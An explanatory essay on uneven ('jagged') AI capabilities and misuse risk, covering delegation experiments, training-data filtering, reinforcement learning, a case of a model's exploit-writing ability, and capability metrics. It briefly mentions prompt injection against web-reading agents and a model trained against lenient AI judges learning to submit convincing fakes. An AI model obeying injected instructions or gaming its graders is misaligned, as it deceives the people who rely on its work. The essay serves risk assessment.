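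A gap in a model's skills protects us only if the people using the model can't fill it. A gap at something most adults can do gives almost no protection against misuse, even if it makes the model look foolish. If people can do all the steps but one, the harm depends on whether the model has a peak at that step. An AI acting alone may therefore need every skill a harm requires, while an AI with a competent helper may need only one of them. The helper could also be a hired specialist, another AI model or ordinary software.

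A serious objection to the 62% is that people often don't know which steps to hand over. The consultants did worse on the brand task with GPT-4 than without it. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested delegation directly. In the study, 449 people recruited online sorted 100 photographs, choosing from ten possible categories for each. Some worked alone, while others could pass any photograph to a Google image-recognition system, whose overall accuracy they knew. In another arrangement, a simple rule assigned people the photographs on which the system's confidence was low.

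| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, with the option to delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, with uncertain cases passed to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice between person and AI each time | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did slightly worse than the AI alone, and their lead over people working without it was small enough to be chance. They could not tell which photographs they were likely to get wrong, and they chose more or less at random which of the hard ones to delegate. They weren't avoiding the AI out of distrust. When Fügener and colleagues told a new group to delegate whenever they felt less than certain, people delegated much more but still didn't beat the AI.

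If a person tossed a coin to decide whether to do each step of the five-step pathway or delegate it to the AI, the chance of completing all five would be about 7%, half the AI's chance alone. Someone who divided the work perfectly except for insisting on doing step 2 themselves would succeed only 14% of the time.

Passing uncertain cases to people worked well in that experiment because the image system's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. This isn't true of every AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about subjects including knowledge, long documents and deception. Choosing between their answers based on confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence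 was little help in identifying those questions.

These experiments suggest that 62% is an upper limit rather than a likely result. But they also made delegation hard, because Fügener's participants had to choose between two ways of doing the same kind of task and never saw the AI's answers. The steps of a harm pathway may differ much more obviously. For example, people need little self-knowledge to see that a chatbot can't do a physical step such as carrying a box. Xu and colleagues found that splitting questions into parts and giving people the parts on which the AI was unsure helped with some tasks, such as questions about long texts, but not with detecting deception. People can also get better at delegating. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, an explanation of how an AI made its predictions improved people's understanding of their own ability, and they then delegated more often and more effectively.

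Even someone who knows whether they or an AI would do each step better may not want to assign every step to the better one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a person has to check the AI's output before taking over from it, and that each extra check takes effort. In their example, a data scientist lets an AI fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and checks only the report. It can be worth leaving the analysis to the AI even if the data scientist would do it better, because taking it over would mean checking the fetched data as well. A gap in the AI's skills is therefore more disruptive in the middle of a pathway than at the end.

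*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes an effect in the other direction, in which workers whose other tasks have been automated can spend more time on those that remain. The person in the example might do better than 90% at step 4 if they had nothing else to do.

### Trying again

So far each pathway has had one attempt. Suppose a model has only a 5% chance of succeeding at a task, but each attempt costs almost nothing and a quick check shows whether it worked. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance of at least one success is about 99.4%. For a task like this, a low success rate in a test that allows one attempt may be falsely reassuring.

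That result needs attempts to be cheap, safe, independent and easy to check. The invented cases below each break one of these conditions.

| Condition | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 100 cheap, independent attempts, with success easy to recognise | 99.4% |
| Money for only three attempts | 14% |
| Each failure has a 10% chance of alerting someone who ends the effort | 34% |
| Half the time the model can never do the task, otherwise it succeeds on 10% of attempts | 50% |
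| Nobody can tell which of the 100 results is right, so one is picked at random | 5% |

In the fourth row, the average success rate is still 5%, but the failures are correlated. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, asking it again may produce the same failure. An assessor can't tell from the 5% alone whether failures are correlated, and has to run repeated attempts on the same task to find out.

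Retrying can also make up for a weak step in a longer pathway. If the AI in the five-step example could make ten independent attempts at step 4 and recognise a success, its chance of completing that step would rise from 20% to 89%. Its overall chance would be about 62%, the same as with the human helper.

But this works only if a failure at step 4 leaves the earlier work intact. Kremer considers production in stages, where a mistake destroys whatever has been made so far, and concludes that the most skilled workers should do the last stages because mistakes there waste the most. His example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and done most of the figure. Similarly, if each failure in a harm pathway means starting again, a weak step late in the pathway is a bigger obstacle than one at the start.

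### Harm that adds up

Some harms accumulate from many small acts, each of which does a little damage. Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write 100,000 messages, half in languages it writes well and half in languages it writes badly. If 2% of the well-written messages deceive someone and none of the others do, there will be 1,000 victims. A less jagged model that deceived 1% of readers in every language would also produce 1,000 victims. For these harms, what matters is the model's average skill, weighted by how often each task comes up.

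The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from an attack by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. AI could raise any of these. A model that wrote no better than a human fraudster but a hundred times faster could still multiply the harm. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms that build up through knock-on effects, such as disruption to the job market.

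The fraudster can also change the mix of tasks. After learning that the jagged model works only in some languages, the fraudster could send all 100,000 messages in those languages. That would produce 2,000 victims, while the smoother model would still produce 1,000.

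## Why models are uneven, and where dangerous peaks can be expected

A fraudster can find out by trial and error which languages a model writes well, but an assessor needs to know in advance how well it performs at many more skills, including some that nobody has thought of testing. Understanding what makes models uneven helps with this. Some causes lie in how developers build and train a model, and others in the kind of work people give it.

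### How text reaches a model

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and passes the model a number for each. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that an algorithm picks the tokens by how often they occur, so a common word may be a single token while a rare one breaks into several. Tokenization is the usual explanation for models miscounting the r's in "strawberry", since they don't receive the word letter by letter.

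The explanation is only partly right, because tokens don't destroy the information about letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that a letter's count in a text is the sum of its counts in each token. If a model receives "strawberry" as "straw" and "berry", it only needs to have learned that the first contains one r and the second two. Counting letters therefore depends on memory, which makes it harder than it looks to us but not impossible.

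Experiments also give mixed support to the usual explanation, that tokenization hides individual letters from models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on tasks involving individual characters and found random strings easier than English in 23 comparisons and harder in only 2. This fits the explanation, because random strings presumably break into short tokens that make their letters easier to identify. But *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models counting the items in a list did 7 to 24 percentage points better when the items were random strings than when they were items with about a quarter as many tokens. If splitting text into more tokens were the problem, the random strings should have been harder.

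Some of these gaps are very narrow. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one leading model counted lists of up to 317 items almost perfectly, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Another could count up to 89 items separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Nobody could have predicted these limits from how the text was split.

Failures such as miscounting letters matter little to an assessor. A model that can run code can count letters with a one-line program, so being bad at counting would not stop it from causing a harm that requires exact counting.

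### What the training data contain

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The model gets a lot of practice in subjects that people write about often and little in the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some kinds of data contribute far more than others to dangerous abilities.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small models from scratch. The models had the same design, but for some of them the researchers removed pretraining documents containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, about 8% of the total. These models did much worse on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of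 text that had been removed largely failed to restore the knowledge.

This is strong evidence that the data caused the difference, since little else changed. But even the unfiltered model got only about half of the questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing. A much larger model might also work out some of what it had not read. And although the filtered models did not remember the missing information, they could still use it when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

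Filters also miss some material, because fragments of an unwanted subject often appear in documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model that had learned some basic French, although its training data seemingly contained none.

What a model learns depends on its training task as well as its data. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained very small networks to make a prediction that depended on only one of five sums. A simple statistical test could then recover that sum from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other four only 5–10%. The networks had learned the arithmetic where the task needed it and hardly anywhere else. Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems do the same.

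*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers a general theory along these lines, in which training has a limited budget and most of it goes to the skills that reduce the model's errors fastest. Shu and Wei prove that concentrating the budget makes the gains uneven, but this follows almost immediately from their assumption that each skill improves roughly in proportion to its share of the budget. They report no experiments. Their theory also allows skills to overlap, so that training one improves another. How much this happens has to be measured, and most of the evidence comes from the next stage of training.

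### Rewards from automatic checks

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. No person has to read the answers, so developers can repeat this on a vast scale. The method suits maths problems with known answers and software that can be checked with tests.

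Toner gives this as her first reason for jaggedness. She contrasts maths and code with business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. She also gives the example of planning a child's summer by choosing among day camps and sleepaway camps, taking into account reviews and where friends are going. Most parents can do this, but it is hard to write a program that scores the resulting plan.

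How reliably answers can be checked seems to matter too. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions improved more in maths than in programming. The paper attributes the difference partly to software tests, which sometimes pass a faulty program or fail a correct one.

Training with automatic checks can leave a model uneven because gains in subjects such as maths don't carry over to everything else. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models trained this way on maths, code or both. On average they improved by 11.08% in maths and 5.82% in code, but got 0.27% worse in fields that depend heavily on knowledge. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved in maths, code and science even when trained on other subjects, but improved in logic, simulation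 and work with tables mostly when trained on those directly. The paper suggests this is because models had already read a great deal of maths, code and science during pretraining. Scores on the hardest maths and programming tests rose much less after training in other subjects.

Other results are harder to reconcile. A small model in *REASONING GYM* (2025) became 21.8% better at algebra after training on games. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training in maths helped with puzzles but often made models worse at programming. *Breaking Barriers*, however, found that maths and code helped each other. These experiments all used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so their exact percentages are a poor guide to how the largest models behave.

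*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes experiments that replaced the automatic checker with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved maths nearly as much as training on maths with a checker. So automatic checks can't be the whole reason that maths improves so easily, and mathematical ability may be partly in place after pretraining. Answers to open-ended questions improved properly only with both a reward model and open-ended practice.

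Together, these studies suggest that a peak is most likely in areas with plenty of written material and answers that a computer can check. Either condition alone is a weaker sign.

### Context, opponents and physical work

Toner's other three reasons concern the work itself. A model can only use what is in its context window, the text it can take in at once. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase. But one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown University manages a research centre's finances, and very little of what that job requires is written down. It involves working through several awkward websites with partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to ask for an exception.

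In some settings, the AI also faces opponents who try to trick it. Scientists using AI in their own research have no such opponents, but an agent that reads web pages may come across a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the page to make the agent misbehave. In military work, the opponent may be another state.

Toner's last reason is physical work. Robots can already do some materials research, such as mixing a compound and measuring its density. But the research her husband does as a chemist involves building parts, finding out why they don't quite work and building new ones. Toner doubts that an AI without years of such tinkering could replace an experienced colleague, even a colleague who only gave advice by video.

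Toner made these observations in a talk and has no measurements to support them. They also mix up what a model can do with what people can easily use it for. A model might manage the Georgetown accounts quite well if somebody wrote everything down for it.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another obstacle, the harm that mistakes can cause. Narayanan finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than ones that shop online, because a bad report does less damage than a bad purchase.

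Someone who intends harm may find several of these obstacles easier to get around. A criminal can pick a target whose software is public and ignore organisations that are hard to understand from outside. Mistakes that would ruin a legitimate business may not harm the criminal if other people bear the consequences. And a company can't do much to trick an intruder's agent it doesn't know about. Cotra also argues that regulation and people's preferences will slow down helpful uses of AI more than harmful ones. Slow adoption in ordinary offices therefore doesn't imply that misuse will be slow as well.

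### Which dangerous skills fit the pattern

The causes can be turned into rough predictions about where dangerous peaks will appear first.

| Skill | Written material | Quick automatic check | Other obstacles | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in public software | Plentiful | Yes, the attack works or it doesn't | Few | Early peak |
| Answering expert questions in biology | Plentiful, unless filtered out | Yes, against an answer key | Few | Early peak |
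| Writing messages that deceive people | Plentiful | Partly, from ratings or replies | People's reactions vary | Fairly early |
| Staying hidden in a company's network for weeks | Some | Only in a simulation | Missing context, active defenders | Later |
| Growing a dangerous organism | Some, but little on manual technique | No, results may take days | Physical work | Late |

The predictions cover the order in which an AI acquires the skills, not the severity of the harms. They also assume the AI works alone. If a person does the laboratory work, the model only has to give good advice, and parts of that task are much closer to the second row than the last.

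A skill can move up the table when a developer builds a way to check it. For example, a simulated company network with a program that detects intruders would let a developer automatically score how well a model stays hidden. Developers have good reasons to build such simulations for defensive work, so an assessor should ask about the environments a model was trained in as well as the documents it was trained on.

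Dangerous skills are hardest to predict when they draw mostly on the same abilities as useful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points out that people could misuse a model's strong programming ability for cyberattacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering training data can limit an ability like hacking, which is closely tied to defending computers.

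### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In 41 of the tasks, the flaw was in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. TechInformed reports that K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 of these tasks on average.

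Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, spread across hundreds of kinds of task. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at hacking as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

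Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and a developer can't recall a model after that. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with such a release. Moonshot removed the security material and security tasks from training but kept general programming. It then compared the result with a version trained without these cuts.

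The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. The version without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek.

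K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement over K3 despite the cuts. Without them, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's, and they removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. This somewhat understates their effect, because allowing three attempts can hide a good deal of unreliability. If every attempt on every task had the same chance of success, the scores would correspond to success rates per attempt of 13% for K3, 54% for K3.1 Pro without the cuts and 43% with them. The cuts would then have removed a little over a quarter of the improvement.

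Most of the new hacking ability probably came from general skill. Writing an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, working out how it might fail, and testing and correcting attempts, all of which ordinary programming exercises train. If general skill is the source, a model can develop a dangerous peak that its developer never aimed for. An assessor should expect the peak in a model that is excellent at programming, even after finding no hacking exercises in its training.

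Other explanations are possible. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security, and the extra training may have taught it to use that knowledge. The filter may also have missed some material. To tell these explanations apart, Moonshot would have had to train a model from scratch without any security material, as O'Brien and colleagues did on a small scale for biology. The comparison therefore shows that removing the material late in training has a limited effect on hacking, but not how well a model could hack if it had never read about security.

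A model can't easily work out from general reasoning which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus, so it has to read about them. The contrast with biology still suggests that facts like these are easier to remove than a skill like debugging, which has thousands of harmless uses. But the two experiments also differed in model size and the kind of test, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

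Gaps can also shrink quickly. K3's score in July reflected a real gap, but in October a model built on it solved more than twice as many tasks, even though Moonshot had tried to limit the new model's abilities.

### Will the gaps fill?

Toner expects unevenness to continue, and describes two common reasons to think it won't. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a person working from home can do, so that companies won't have to adapt. Others expect AI to take over AI research and then fix whatever AI is still bad at. Toner says they may be right, and accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but she thinks they pay too little attention to the transition. She compares the transition to mixing hot and cold fluid, which will end up at one temperature but still has hot and cold patches long after the mixing starts.

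There is good evidence that particular gaps in models' abilities are closing. Scores have risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which includes many freelance projects that are messy and hard to check automatically. Google's Gemini became less uneven between two generations on the tests Morris and colleagues used. Moonshot AI reports that its broad training improved K3.1 Pro in every field the training covered.

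Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how far practice on games, code and simulations will carry over to messy real-world tasks. Cotra thinks it could. Narayanan thinks AI will often have to learn inside real organisations, which takes time because people are reluctant to be test subjects. He says substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view. The improvement in algebra after training on games is transfer, but a computer can check answers in algebra too. The models that improved at maths and code without improving in knowledge-heavy fields fit Narayanan's view better.

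Automated AI research may not fill the gaps evenly either. A researcher, human or AI, has to be able to tell whether a change to a model helped. That is easy for maths and hard for planning an event, so automated research might at first increase the lead of skills that are already strong. It could also produce better simulations and reward models for weak skills, but an AI judge is only useful if it is hard to fool. The AI judges tried on the Remote Labor Index were far too generous to GPT-5.5, and a model trained against them might mainly learn to submit more convincing fakes.

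The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A model could surpass humans at every task and still exceed them by far more at some tasks than at others, so its profile would remain jagged even after it had no gaps below human level. For judging danger, it is more urgent to know when a model becomes good enough at the particular steps a harm requires. The evidence so far supports Toner's expectation that abilities will arrive at different times, but it gives no reason to count on any particular gap lasting.

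The order in which capabilities arrive also affects defence. If AI improved evenly, people who want to use it against pandemics or cyberattacks could wait for better models. Toner argues that if progress is jagged, they should push those uses forward now, so that defensive skills are among the peaks.

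## Measuring a capability profile and what an overall score leaves out

An assessor can get some idea of where a model's peaks will be from how developers trained it, but somebody still has to measure them. In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to turn a model's test scores into a profile, and the profile into a single number for jaggedness. Other researchers combine test scores into a single number for overall ability. Such numbers are easy to compare and track over time, but an assessor needs to know how much they reveal about a particular dangerous skill.

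### Deciding what to test

Every profile starts from a list of things to test. The list might consist of cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists group under ten to twenty headings, or of practical skills such as coding and mathematics. Practical skills are easier to relate to real work, but there are a great many of them. One US government database contains 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. A list can also follow what people and companies already use AI for.

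Practical skills seem the most useful to measure when judging danger, because the steps of a harm pathway are practical. A high score for "reasoning" doesn't show whether a model can write an exploit, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that success on cognitive tests may not carry over to real tasks. They add that a list of abilities taken from human psychology may leave out abilities that people don't have. A list based on current use would reveal danger late, because it would include a harmful use only after people had adopted it.

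A capability profile can also cover only the abilities that have tests. Fang and colleagues sorted 15,934 research papers on language models into 14 domains of ability. Reasoning featured in more than a fifth of the papers, as did understanding the meaning of language, while six domains each featured in fewer than 2%. Coverage was often narrow within a domain too, and in 10 of the 14, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of that domain's papers. Because the study counted papers rather than tests, it is only a rough guide to what an assessor can measure. Still, a profile assembled from existing benchmarks will probably have blanks, which a reader can easily mistake for weaknesses.

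### Turning scores into a profile

A model's 13 points in a maths contest and its 41% on a set of puzzles are on different scales. Morris and colleagues put them on the same one by working out how far each score is from a human average, in standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then cap z at a limit C. If C is 3, the value they use as an example, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The capped scores make up the jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is the jaggedness index J:

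J = √( [(z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (z_N − m)²] / N )

Here N is the number of tests and m is the average of the capped scores. J is 0 when all the scores are equal, and it can't be larger than C.

Their scores for the two Gemini models came from the 15-question maths contest AIME 2025 and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

| | Maths contest | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
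| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: score | 13.20 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: z | 1.99 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: score | 14.25 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: z | 2.29 | 0.47 |

With only two scores, J is half the distance between them. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. J fell because the newer model improved by 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.30 on maths.

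Morris and colleagues offer this as a demonstration and do not endorse the two tests. With only two tests, the result depends heavily on which ones they picked. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average in the maths contest but only 1.57 above it on the puzzles, so a model that made no mistakes on either would still have a J of 0.47.

The human groups differ as well. Morris and colleagues describe the people who produced the maths scores as experts, but not the people who produced the puzzle scores. If they had used ordinary adults for both, Gemini 2.5 Pro would presumably have been further ahead in maths and looked more jagged.

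### Peaks that the index hides

J measures how spread out the scores are, regardless of which skills they belong to. A model that scores 2 for hacking and −1 for poetry has the same J as one with the two scores swapped. The full profile distinguishes them, and Morris and colleagues see this as its main use for safety. They imagine one model that is very persuasive but often wrong about facts, and another that is good at attacking computers but easy to talk out of its safeguards. These models would need different precautions.

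The cap creates another problem for anyone judging how dangerous a model is. Each of the three invented models below has ten skills, nine of them at the same level.

| | Nine skills | Tenth skill | J with a cap of 3 | J without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0 | 8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Model C | 1 | 8 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 reaches 3, and nobody alive is likely to reach 8. With the cap, Models A and B have the same profile and so the same J. Suppose A, B and C are successive versions of one model, and the tenth skill is hacking. Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in J from one generation to the next could be an early warning. Here J would stay the same and then fall, so the model would seem to be getting smoother even though its hacking had gone from the level of a rare expert to far beyond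 any human.

Without a cap, a single extraordinary score can outweigh all the others, and on a task that no human can do, the human standard deviation is zero, so z has no finite value. Morris and colleagues admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to what the best 1% or 0.1% of people achieve. A cap may suit a customer choosing between products, but someone assessing danger should keep the uncapped score for every dangerous skill.

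Removing the cap doesn't help if the test is too easy. The maximum score in the maths contest is 15, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 2.50 as one that could barely answer all the contest questions.

Assessors also have to decide whether to test a model alone or with tools. The method compares an unaided model with unaided people, but an attacker would give the model whatever software it could use. Morris and colleagues recommend also measuring complete systems, which seems more relevant for judging misuse.

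### One general ability or many

An overall score would be a good guide to dangerous skills if models that were good at one thing were usually good at everything. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, which he attributed to a single general intelligence.

AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

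Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a general ability. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then repeats the search on the remaining variation. The first component captured about half of the variation, and its main weights were all positive and fairly similar. In sets of human mental tests, the first component typically captures 40–60%.

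The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were about as small as those random data would produce.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the strong general component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies every task, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and must be improved separately, but developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the dangers would differ. In a deep world, any general improvement would also make a model better at hacking and at the biology used to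 make weapons, whereas in a contingent world those skills would improve only if the developer worked on them or on something close to them.

Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Kimi K3.1 Pro is evidence for the deep world, because its hacking improved greatly even though Moonshot AI removed the hacking exercises from its training. But hacking is so close to ordinary programming that the improvement would not be very surprising in the contingent world either.

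Models still perform unevenly across maths and programming. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 score 130 and 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of newer models.

| | Overall | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
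| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

These scores are close together. GPT-6 Astra's maths score is higher than its overall score by only a fifth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. But the differences are large enough to change how the models rank. An assessor who used the overall score to choose one model to test for hacking would pick GPT-6 Astra, although Claude Fable 5.1 is better at software, the skill closest to hacking.

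The component analysis may also make models look more uniform than they are. Many models had no score on many benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar entries in the data. A component also captures only what several benchmarks share, so the analysis can't separate an unusual strength that shows up on a single benchmark from noise. Some of the leftover variation is surely noise, but it could also include a dangerous peak. None of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component tests hacking or laboratory biology.

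### Similar shapes at different levels

An overall percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare such a score to being told that a high jumper cleared 85% of attempts, but not how high the bar was. Someone who knows that the jumper can clear two metres can predict whether they will clear the bar at any height.

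To measure how demanding each question is, Prunty and colleagues listed 18 cognitive abilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 for a question that doesn't need the ability to 5 for one that needs a very high level of it. Two language models used these scales to rate nearly 20,000 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight, because demanding questions tend to need several abilities at once. A statistical model then estimated each system's abilities from which questions it got right and wrong. This method doesn't need a human baseline, which caused trouble in the two-test example.

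Prunty and colleagues profiled three Google models and three OpenAI models, and the profiles had very similar shapes. The systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects and actions. Scores varied much more between abilities than between systems. This is the best evidence so far that an overall score can be informative about particular abilities. Someone who knew the usual shape and a new system's overall level could make a reasonable guess at most of its eight scores.

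Planning was an important exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.70 across the eight abilities and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.38, a difference of 0.32. In planning, they scored 4.25 and 2.37, a difference of 1.88, or nearly two levels on the difficulty scale. Anyone who estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro's planning from its overall level and the usual profile shape would have badly underestimated it. This matters because long harm pathways require planning.

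The size of that difference is uncertain because the statistical model didn't clearly separate planning from the other two weak abilities. The questions were nearly all text, with few long tasks and little use of tools. Few questions reached level 4 on any ability and none reached level 5, so the study can't show how high the strongest abilities go. Three of the six systems were small or older OpenAI models. The abilities tested were general ones that any office job might need, and systems with similar profiles across language, planning and memory could still have different profiles across virology and hacking.

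### Task lengths in different fields

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses time as its measure of difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR's calculation assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length of a task doubles:

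odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

Here h is the horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the odds of success fall as t increases. In METR's software tests β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of t divides the odds by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed at a 20-minute task about 80% of the time.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks. The leading models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, maths contests and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving was growing much more slowly, doubling about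 every 20 months.

A model with a 100-minute horizon in software and a two-minute horizon in computer use has horizons that differ by a factor of 50. With β at 0.6, it would complete a two-minute task 97% of the time in software but only 50% of the time in computer use.

METR warns that each of these estimates is noisy. For some benchmarks only an overall score was available, so METR had to assume a value for β. In one of the two computer-use benchmarks, 75% of the failures its creators examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks, so better clicking might have removed much of the gap. The measure also fails in some fields. For example, models did hardly any worse on questions about long videos than about short ones, so a time horizon means little there.

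An AI system's success can be uneven even among software tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An assessor who knew only the horizon could not tell which of these groups a particular dangerous task would fall into.

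The time horizons of 2025 are long out of date. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

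The update also covered work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a model can handle a week of programming and still be unable to design a useful evaluation of AI.

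Very long time horizons are hard to measure precisely. In March 2026 the best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but hardly changed the doubling time.

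Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A 50-fold difference between fields may also represent a smaller difference in ability than it seems to, if most of it falls between 2 and 30 minutes.

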